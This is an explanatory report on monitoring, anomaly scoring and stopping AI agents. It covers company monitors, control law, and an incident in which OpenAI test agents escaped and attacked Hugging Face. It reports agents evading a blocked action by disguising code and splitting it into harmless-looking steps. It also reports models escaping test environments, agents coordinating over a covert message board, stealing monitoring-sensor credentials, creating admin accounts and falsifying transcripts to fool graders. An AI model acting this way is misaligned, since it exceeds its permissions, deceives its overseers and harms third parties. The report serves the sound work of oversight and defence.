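A stop meant to prevent losses can cause one if it leaves a task half done. Suppose the invoice agent loses its access after scheduling a payment but before marking the invoice as paid. The next person or agent to open the file may pay the supplier again.

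Microsoft's toolkit handles this by pairing each step of a longer operation with another step that undoes it. If the last step fails, the toolkit runs the undoing steps in reverse order. In one of its examples, an agent drafts an email, sends it and updates a customer database. A program can restore the database, but it can't unsend the email, so the undoing step for the email might be to send an apology. The company could reduce the problem by putting irreversible steps last in the agent's tasks, and by letting a task finish once it has taken an irreversible step, unless the event is severe.

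Restricting an agent may not stop actions it has already queued. An agent might schedule a payment at 10:00 for the bank's 17:00 run and lose its payment tool at 10:05. If the payment software only checks whether somebody approved the payment, the money will still go out. Shajari proposes giving each state of the agent's authority a version number and stamping every approval with it. A trading order approved under version 41 fails the check if a restriction has since created version 42, and the agent must ask for approval again. In his tests, a gateway rejected such out-of-date orders before they reached a simulated broker. The tests covered one kind of work and involved no real money, but the check is so simple that there seems little reason for a payment system to omit it.

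### Offering an alternative to a blocked action

Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) quotes the product chief of Airlock, a security vendor, as saying that blocked agents look for other routes to their goal, however risky. Airlock's product therefore gives the agent the reason for a refusal, along with an alternative if an administrator has written one. The invoice agent might learn that it can't pay a new bank account but can send the invoice to a named colleague.

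The security company Check Point has tested this idea, which it calls steering. ETN, a Finnish technology site, reports that offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and that the agents finished their tasks nearly as often as they did with no security. ETN gives no figures, and because the test took place in a research environment, it doesn't measure how any commercial product performs.

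In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) used database tables to record how data moved through an agent's work, and checked each movement against written policies. When the agent broke a policy, the software returned specific advice on how to proceed. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without any defence. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tested a guard that can tell an agent to revise its plan. Some of the comparison guards also suppressed attacks well, but often by preventing the legitimate task too.

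A blocked agent most needs an alternative when the alarm was false. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) followed what agents did after a guard intervened. In 12 of the 13 cases where the guard rightly blocked an action, the agent later completed the authorised one. In all nine cases where the guard wrongly blocked an authorised action, the agent never achieved the authorised result. *TACT-Bench* (2026) reports that all ten harmless tasks that one guard interrupted went on to fail. The numbers of wrongly blocked tasks are small, but they suggest that agents recover fairly well from correct blocks and badly from mistaken ones, perhaps because a mistaken block leaves no other legitimate route. *TACT-Bench* also found that a guard that blocked 32.2% of the calls it checked was not proportionally safer than one that blocked 7.1%.

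Steering is risky if an attacker controls the agent, because every explanation of a refusal teaches the attacker something about the rules. According to ETN, Check Point would immediately and automatically stop a hijacked agent, but steer one that is too determined to finish its job, which it considers the much more common problem. An anomaly score can't distinguish the two cases. Until someone has investigated, the invoice company could offer alternatives after ordinary refusals and withhold them after a severe event.

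### How circuit breakers backfired in China

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for decades, and these can fail when their thresholds are too close together. China's market-wide circuit breakers took effect on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. The index fell through both limits that day and again on 7 January, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour, including the pause. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days.

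Many people blamed a *magnet effect*, in which traders who fear a halt rush to sell before it happens and so push the price towards the limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, 2024) analyses this effect with a mathematical model, in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the level that triggers it.

The Chinese case alone doesn't prove the effect, since worries about the economy and the currency were also driving prices down. The narrow gap between the limits probably made matters worse, because once trading resumed after the 5% pause, a further fall of 2 percentage points would close the market. The American limits are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020 the S&P 500 hit the 7% limit on four days but never reached 13%. The two crises differed in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

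The invoice company's limits are too close together, as China's were. They are only about 12 minutes apart, so an employee who gets a message when the extra logging starts has about 45 minutes before the full stop. Except after a severe event, the company could keep each control in place for half an hour before moving to the next. That would give the employee more time to respond and the company time to see whether the milder control had worked.

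A magnet effect can occur only if someone can see the limit approaching. The invoice agent can't see its own score, and the company should keep it that way. Staff may be more of a problem, because if a dashboard shows that approvals are about to become compulsory, employees with urgent invoices could rush them through and raise the score further. Check Point also warns that people start to work around security measures that interrupt them too readily.

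### Agents that depend on one another

Stopping one agent can make others look faulty. Suppose a reporting agent reads the invoice agent's payment records every hour. When the invoice agent stops, no new records arrive, and the reporting agent keeps retrying its queries. This raises its score and triggers its own ladder of controls, so the company loses the use of both agents because of one alarm. A notice like the one in AWS's sequence would let the reporting agent use yesterday's figures. The notice should also make the scoring software keep the reporting agent at a mild control for a while, though the rules for severe events must stay active.

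Sometimes other agents are affected too. Laurmaa (2026), a research engineer at Check Point, warns in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* that when one agent changes its position, the rest of its group can follow. Isolating only the agent with the highest score could then be too late. The operator should at least increase logging for every agent that has recently exchanged messages with it. If the stopped agent has started subagents, the operator should also revoke their permissions, or they will continue its work.

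A limit on a whole group of agents can catch what individual limits miss. In an example from Siddique, three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls within a minute. Each might be within its own limit, but their total of 105 exceeds the group's limit of 100, so the software slows them all down. Slowing them is milder than stopping any of them, and it doesn't require knowing which agent is at fault.

Stopping everything is harder. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that a company can turn off individual servers, but that a very capable AI system runs across many computers. An operator therefore needs a current list of where its agents run and which credentials they hold before it can promise a full stop.

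### When the scorer itself fails

The operator has to decide beforehand whether agents may continue if the scoring software crashes, runs out of time or loses its connection to the logs. A system *fails open* if it lets actions through when its check stops working, and *fails closed* if it refuses them. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) recommends failing closed. He tested a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause that needs human approval, and a breaker for agents stuck in a loop.

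An attacker can cause the failure on purpose. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes text that keeps a checking model busy until it reaches its time or word limit. In one experiment, a checker that hit one of these limits passed malicious content it would normally have blocked. In another, the system refused any action whose check took longer than 30 seconds. It blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three of its ten tasks instead of five. Other agents that shared the checker waited up to 146 seconds. Using a more capable checking model doesn't solve the problem, because the attack works by giving the checker instructions, which better models follow more faithfully.

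This attack doesn't work on a purely statistical scorer, such as a CUSUM of tool calls, because it doesn't interpret text, but such a scorer can still crash. Failing closed causes little delay if crashes are rare. A scorer that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, which would delay about 15 invoices. At 99%, it would be down for about seven hours and delay about 150.

The company can set different rules for different actions. While the scorer is down, the agent could keep reading invoices and matching them to purchase orders, but its payments would wait. The software that enforces the controls should run separately from the scorer and save the current level. Otherwise, a restart would lift an agent's restrictions without warning.

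A scorer that is stuck at zero is more dangerous than one that has crashed, because everything looks normal. A good way to detect this is to feed the scorer a planted abnormal task every hour and check that the score rises. This is a better test than having the scorer send a signal every minute to show that it is running, because a stuck program might still send the signal. The controls need testing too. AWS recommends a full containment drill every three months, and mosiddi lists nine ready-made faults for such tests, including tool timeouts, corrupted memory and a manipulated trust score.

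## What do AI companies run today, and what does the law ask of them?

The invoice agent's ladder combines a baseline, a running score and automatic controls. The large AI companies use each of these somewhere, but seldom in the same system. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly have another model review what their internal agents did, without comparing it with a baseline. OpenAI also tightens some controls automatically as warnings about its customers add up. Google is testing a detector that starts with statistics.

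### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can access some company systems and examine the code of their own safeguards. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session after it ends, including the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and their results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules, and assigns a category and severity level. Staff review only the suspicious sessions, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

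OpenAI's automated monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes of its end, and any human investigation comes after that. A mistake in the first minute of a four-hour session could therefore go unreviewed for almost four and a half hours. The monitor can help OpenAI limit and repair damage, but it can't block an action.

As of March 2026, the monitor covered more than 99.9% of this traffic, and most of the uncovered traffic came from custom or local setups. In five months it read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were testing the safeguards. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming. That is one alert per 20,000 sessions even if the total was only 20 million, and six or seven alerts a day, which a small team could investigate properly.

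In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled code in steps small enough that none looked alarming, then switched to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI found that the wording of its instructions had encouraged this. Changing the wording made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

The monitor judges each session against rules and intentions rather than a baseline, so this is not anomaly scoring. Without a baseline, it can flag a fault that has been present since an agent's first day, but only if the judging model recognises the problem. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but this is a fairly easy test, since people tend to report what is easy to notice. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor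 misses in real work.

OpenAI could still set a baseline for the number of alerts and score each week against it. A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, with a standard deviation of about 7 from chance alone. If a new model doubled the weekly number to 92, the anomaly score would be almost 7. OpenAI would first have to remove the alerts caused by its own tests and allow for growth in the number of sessions.

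Outside reviewers have since found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system, and the company says it has patched them, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### How Anthropic samples its agents' work

Anthropic described a similar system in an April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Two monitors, both running on the older Claude Opus 4.6, cover most of the company's internal users. The first checks all output, including reasoning, from the most common agent software, but not the prompts. The second also checks the prompts, but it samples only 25% of the exchanges in which those common agents take an action and 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. It also checks everything the first monitor flags.

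Sampling is more likely to catch at least one action from a long session than any particular action. If an agent takes ten actions in a session, a 25% sample has about a 94% chance of including at least one of them, and a 0.2% sample has about a 2% chance. A harmful act that takes a single step, such as one forged payment, has only a 25% or 0.2% chance of being sampled.

Each monitor flags about 1% of the traffic it reads. For the monitor that reads prompts, a second stage discards 95% of the flags and summarises the rest. Researchers read about 50 sessions a week from the whole system. The second stage keeps the work manageable but can also discard real problems. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The monitors flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through this route, probably because the second stage concentrates on actions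 that could lead to a catastrophe.

Anthropic also changes these filters regularly without measuring how each change affects detection. The maintainers of the Sigma rules had the same problem with their exclusions. Replaying old incidents after every change would be an easy way to notice when a filter starts to hide them.

Using Claude to monitor Claude raises the possibility of collusion, in which one model helps to hide another's misbehaviour. A CUSUM of tool calls doesn't carry this risk. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some chosen at random, from settings in which Claude had graded or monitored the new model. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering with the scores. This makes widespread collusion less likely, but the researchers could easily have missed rare cases.

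None of this stops an agent. When staff found strange behaviour, they reported it on the company's internal chat and decided how much effort to spend on it.

### An automatic stop for tests

Anthropic added a faster response after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. A single detection is enough for the classifier to block the action before the tool call runs, end the task and alert a person.

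The company put a similar classifier into some of its reinforcement learning environments. It had to modify the design because a model that loses its reward when an action is blocked may learn to evade the classifier instead of avoiding the forbidden action.

Before these changes, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, so incidents could go undiscovered for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, which occurred in January 2026 but was discovered only in August.

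The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. The first stage took little compute, which made a search of this size practical, but it could find only incidents that left one of those signs.

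How well automatic alarms work also depends on how people respond to them. Anthropic uses monitors to find training environments that reward cheating. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

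Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low, and includes an appendix on how the company monitors internal use. METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems, reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards were strong.

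They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall rating was reassuring, but this criticism is significant because a company that relies on its models' limited capabilities for safety will need better monitoring as those models improve.

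The review was fairly light, since the reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from internal agents in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

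### Scores that belong to customers

OpenAI's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology are closer to control escalation, because warnings about an account accumulate and lead to stricter treatment. The first two steps in the table below come from an OpenAI help page for GPT-5.6. The third comes from OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers companies that connect their own software to the models OpenAI rates as most capable of cyberattacks.

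| What OpenAI does | What triggers it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an extra check on one request | The content of the request or the response | When the check is finished |
| Runs an extra check on every request, whatever its subject | A high volume of recent requests that look risky | When a temporary period is over and recent activity looks acceptable |
| Withdraws access to the model | Suspicious cybersecurity activity above a threshold | After seven days, or sooner if an appeal succeeds |

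New risky requests extend the period of extra checks. This works much like the cool-down in the invoice agent's ladder. OpenAI doesn't publish either threshold, perhaps because an attacker who knew it could stay just below it.

Such a threshold can count flags or measure their share of all requests, and the choice affects who is restricted first. A security researcher who sends 1,000 requests a day, of which 1% look risky, gets ten flags a day. An attacker who sends 50 requests, of which 10% look risky, gets five. A count would restrict the researcher first. A percentage would restrict the attacker first, but an attacker who also sent many ordinary requests could stay below the threshold. OpenAI refers to a high *volume* of risky requests, which suggests a count, but it may well use other information too.

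This scheme scores the customer, not the AI system. If the invoice agent started paying forged invoices, its requests would have nothing to do with hacking or biology, so the account would stay in good standing. The scheme would detect a faulty agent only in special cases, for example if a hidden instruction in an email made the agent try to break into other computers. The company therefore can't rely on its model provider to notice most faults in its agent.

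The company could also lose the agent because of someone else's activity. If it doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may withdraw access from the whole organisation. For example, if the company's security team tested its own network with the same model as the invoice agent and crossed the threshold, the agent could lose its model for a week, and 3,500 invoices would wait unless the company had another model ready. If the company does provide separate identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review.

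For the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a milder response, in which automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills. The customer still got an answer, and a notice showed which model had produced it. OpenAI planned to replace checks on whole accounts with checks on single requests in most cases, but the later rules for GPT-5.6 still include both. Checks on single requests are fairer to a customer with one odd question, while an account's history can reveal an attack split into harmless-looking parts.

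### Customers who did nothing wrong

OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may flag legitimate security research and defensive work, because it is still calibrating them. It tells customers that a warning notice doesn't in itself mean they have broken its rules. Customers can report a mistake by giving the response a thumbs-down, but this doesn't immediately lift the checks on their account. If the system repeatedly blocks a customer by mistake, the customer has to contact support with details such as the exact message, the time and the request ID.

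Professionals can apply for Trusted Access, a programme that reduces these interruptions for approved people and work. The programme adds the kind of context that Snowflake found its own alarms lacked. But approval is not automatic, and a security firm whose staff have access can't extend it to its clients.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with biologists. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that keeping false negatives on biological weapons very low means "having significant false positives", despite months of work on the classifiers. He added that biologists joke about how restrictive the models are and that competitors use this to win customers. This is fairly strong evidence that the problem is real, because admitting it goes against the company's commercial interest, but it doesn't show how many people are affected.

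The cost rule explains why a company might accept this. Suppose a wrongly blocked question costs a biologist $50 worth of time, and a successful attempt to make a weapon would cause $1 billion of damage. Blocking a question is then cheaper than answering it whenever the chance that the block prevents such an attempt is above 1 in 20 million. At a threshold that low, nearly everyone the classifier blocks will be innocent, so the company should at least make appeals quick.

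The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations. A classifier that is off raises no alarms, and neither does an anomaly scorer stuck at zero. A daily test that sent a harmless request that the classifiers should block through every route would probably have revealed the gap within a day.

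### Google's statistical first pass

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection is closer to the method described so far than the OpenAI and Anthropic systems are. When Help Net Security described it, it was in private preview, available only to selected customers. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. In the first, statistical methods and small machine learning models scan all traffic for unusual sessions. A large language model then checks whether those sessions show a real problem. A third layer can examine individual tool calls and their arguments.

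Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an agent that answers questions about a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting 100 items further on each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Every call succeeds without breaking a rule. The first layer of Google's system flags the number of calls and the repetition. The second analyses the conversation and classifies it as systematic copying of the catalogue.

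The resulting alert has a severity of "critical" and a probability of 95%. It includes the reasoning and recommended responses, such as limiting how often this user can call the tool. Google sends such alerts to its Security Command Center, the console where a customer's security staff see their other warnings.

Using layers costs much less than having a large model read everything, as OpenAI does. Suppose the first layer is the detector from the base-rate example, which flags about 1,010 of 100,000 sessions a day, and the language model then keeps 90% of the harmful ones and clears 95% of the rest. Staff would see eight or nine true alarms and about 50 false ones. The share of true alarms would rise from less than 1% to about 15%, and the language model would read only one session in 100.

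The language model never reviews sessions that the first layer classifies as ordinary, so this design would miss the forged invoice. Google could reduce this risk by also sending the language model a small random sample of those sessions, much as Anthropic samples its internal traffic.

Google doesn't explain in its overview what the first layer treats as normal, so a customer can't tell whether it compares an agent with its own history or with other agents. In the inventory example, a stocktaker who copies the whole catalogue every quarter would look just like a competitor stealing it, unless the baseline covers more than three months or the language model has information about who the user is.

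The detector analyses sessions separately from the agent's live work, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but by default it doesn't stop anything. At one call a second, the agent could copy a catalogue of 10,000 items in less than two minutes, possibly before the alert arrived. Customers can write code that retrieves the alerts and blocks later tool calls, or halts a later turn of the conversation, once the severity and probability pass their chosen thresholds. Customers should check that the 95% figure is calibrated for their own traffic before using it this way.

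The detector also works only for agents built with Google's development kit and running on its platform, with logs stored in the United States that include the full prompts and responses. It finds suitable agents automatically but doesn't analyse them until the customer switches analysis on, so a list of "monitored agents" may include some that it isn't analysing. Google is also working on a way for customers to describe in plain language the anomalies they want detected and test the result on past traffic, which would amount to a replay.

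Besides Microsoft's toolkit, another related product is Sentry, which Nvidia launched in September 2026 to monitor and quarantine agents at the hardware level, according to IT Brew.

### Does the law require anomaly scoring?

The main legal measures and proposals require, at most, monitoring and a way to stop the system. None requires an operator to calculate an anomaly score.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Monitoring | Ability to stop | Anomaly score |
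|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | In force since 2024, with these duties starting later | Required | Required | Not required |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A bill in the US House of Representatives | Not directly required | Required | Not required |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with standards still to come | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The invoice agent would probably not count as one. The developer of a high-risk agent, such as one that ranks job applications, would have to build it to record events automatically. People would also have to be able to monitor how it works, notice and deal with anomalies, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

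The Act mentions anomalies but doesn't prescribe a baseline, a threshold or any numerical measure. A trained employee who reads a sample of the rankings every day might satisfy it, although an anomaly score would make the employee's work easier. Automatic escalation of controls would not be enough by itself, because the Act requires that a person be able to understand and overrule the system.

After the sale, the developer must keep collecting and analysing data on how the agent performs, which the Act calls *post-market monitoring*. It must also generally report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them. The employer that uses the agent must monitor it too, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. That minimum is short for investigating a slow or hidden problem. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and a company that kept logs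 for only six months would have deleted the evidence by then.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties, which include assessing and reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. Here too, the Act leaves the choice of monitoring method open.

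### The American proposals

The most detailed U.S. proposal on shutdowns is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering AI systems to others, if the computing power used to develop such a system would cost more than $100 million. The invoice company would have no duties under the bill, but its model provider might.

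A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users, and suspend any account or pattern of use that it or the government identifies as dangerous. The Department of Homeland Security would have to *consider* requiring a graduated response, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability, or returning to an earlier version. This resembles escalating controls, but evidence of a credible risk, rather than an anomaly score, would trigger it. The department would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

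The bill defines reportable incidents quite narrowly. They include a loss of control, interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. A company would have to report such an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Since the bill does not directly require monitoring, a company that monitors less carefully would have less to report. The government could reduce the incentive to do so by setting a minimum standard for monitoring along with the duty to report.

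If the government ordered a shutdown, the company could ask it to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model and its operating records. These would help investigators, as the snapshot in AWS's containment sequence does. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

Jason Rebholz, who heads a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is nearly impossible to implement, and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. The bill would require less than that, because each company would only need to be able to stop its own technology. His objection is stronger for models that anyone can download, since a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. The bill would require the department to consider how a developer releases its model when deciding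 which systems to cover.

The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. IT Brew also mentions a Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button". At state level, California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but it doesn't specify how they must monitor their agents.

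The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This follows an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until they are published, it will be unclear whether the auditors have to check how well a company monitors its agents.

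## What did the alarms do before and during the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several alarms had gone off in the weeks before. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a channel OpenAI had not intended them to have, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

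OpenAI was measuring how well these agents could hack, so it had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. Most of the attack came from a model it never planned to release, and the monitors that read the reasoning of its internal coding agents did not run on these tests. The case is therefore little evidence of how often alarms miss harm in ordinary use, but it is more useful as evidence of how people handle the alarms they get.

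On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline. The table follows that timeline, and its last column gives the most likely weak point at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What followed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July alarm don't know about the board | Linking |
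| 27 June | A security tool reports a port sweep | Staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop | Response |
| 4 and 5 July | A shared server fails, and an alert follows the next day | Staff shut down and rebuild the server, and tests resume on 7 July | Late detection, then a hasty restart |
| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI lists no alert | Agents break into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July | Detection |
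| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Linking |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual identity-related calls | Staff begin to stop the tests five and a half hours later | Speed of response |

### The alarm of 27 June

On 27 June, the security tool reported a port sweep, which is a search across a network for services that accept connections. Responders correctly traced it to a cybersecurity test. They also found that the agents were using a shared server that supplied software packages as a message board and a route through the network. The alarm threshold was low enough to catch the sweep, but after the investigation the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

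OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are expected to scan things, so the alarm looked like the authorised security work that made up most of Snowflake's alerts. But a test's rules may let an agent attack the target and not the network that runs the test, so knowing which test had caused the alarm did not show whether the agents had stayed within its limits.

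The cost rule would probably have justified a pause. Suppose pausing the test would have wasted $50,000 of computing and staff time, and a break-in at another company would cost $10 million. A pause is then worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing a break-in. However, stopping that one run would not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started in July. Someone would also have had to keep the tests paused until OpenAI understood the message board.

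The sighting in late May should have made the June alarm more worrying. Agents still using a forbidden channel a month later are harder to explain innocently than a port sweep in a hacking test or a single agent leaving an odd note on a server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that the message board existed, although one team had seen it in May and responders had found it again in June. A shared incident log, searchable by server name, might have connected the two sightings.

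DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that two employees had warned executives even earlier, months before the incident, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. This is evidence of pressure to keep tests running, but it doesn't show that the on-call staff felt that pressure on 27 June.

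No outsider with access to OpenAI's records has published an assessment of these decisions. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, but their assignment covered how the agents behaved and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. That reasoning is the main thing missing from the public record.

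### The restart after 5 July

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made the shared server unavailable, and an alert followed on 5 July. By then the agents had held administrator access to the server for almost nine days. OpenAI discovered this access because the server failed, so agents that used the server less heavily might have kept their access longer.

Staff responded much more firmly this time. They took the server offline, saved its storage for investigators, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. They brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

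In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security expert Jake Williams calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI added no monitoring to detect further attacks on a server it knew the agents were targeting. He was working from the published report, so he may not know of every measure OpenAI took. But his general point is sound. Finding one attack makes another more likely, so the threshold for acting should fall after an incident. If some odd traffic is ten times as common during an attack as at other times, seeing it raises a 0.1% chance of an attack to only 1%, but a 10% chance to 53%.

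OpenAI also restarted the tests without a trial period like the one the invoice agent would need after losing its payment tool. It could have run a small batch of tests under close watch first. The agents reached the internet less than a day after the tests resumed, so even a short trial might have revealed the problem.

### Eight days without an alarm

The first data left Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The next alert in OpenAI's timeline came more than eight days later, on 19 July, so detection failed even though there was plenty to detect.

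On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet. A blocked connection from an agent that should have no internet access is easy to detect and a fairly clear signal, but OpenAI mentions no alert about it. The message board was another signal. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or more than 500 an hour, on a server meant to distribute software.

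The number of new entries on that server would have been a natural measure for anomaly scoring. The fleet-wide total would have been a better signal than each agent's count, because the average agent on the board contributed only about 58 messages and files in those five days. However, a baseline recorded in June could have treated the messages as normal, because agents had first written a file to OpenAI's package server on 20 April and had used it as a message board since 12 May.

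METR found that agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. The agents were trying to fool the software that graded them. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different records, but METR's finding is a good reason to compare an agent's transcript with logs the agent cannot alter.

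Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. In IANS's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (2026), the security expert Jeff Brown says OpenAI's delay in recognising its own system as the attacker was a failure of monitoring, attribution and disclosure. OpenAI was running hacking tests that week and had just dealt with a compromised server, so it would have been sensible to check whether its own agents had contacted Hugging Face. This might have been difficult, since much of the traffic took indirect routes.

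### Five and a half hours on 19 July

At 12:03 on 19 July, the security tool reported unusual identity-related calls (requests concerning accounts and permissions). Of all the alerts, this was the closest to an anomaly score, though OpenAI doesn't say how the tool decides what is unusual. The agents had by then turned to OpenAI's own systems, and the alert concerned their activity there, not at Hugging Face. If they had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have first learned of its role in the incident from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

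Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. While they investigated, the attack continued:

- At 14:43, agents stole credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert.
- At 15:59, they gained full control of a machine outside their container.
- At 16:48, they created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

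A pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come more than two hours before the first of these events. The stolen sensor credentials are especially worrying because they could have helped the agents interfere with the monitoring.

On 20 July, staff blocked the test from running anywhere, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these, which helped show that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. On 23 July it reported that all work with the main model's family had stopped. Its list of what was running had been incomplete, however, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

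### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI has since announced what it calls a common monitoring baseline for its research systems. "Baseline" here means a minimum set of things to monitor everywhere, such as account activity and network traffic, not a record of normal behaviour. The company is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automatic tests of whether its controls still work.

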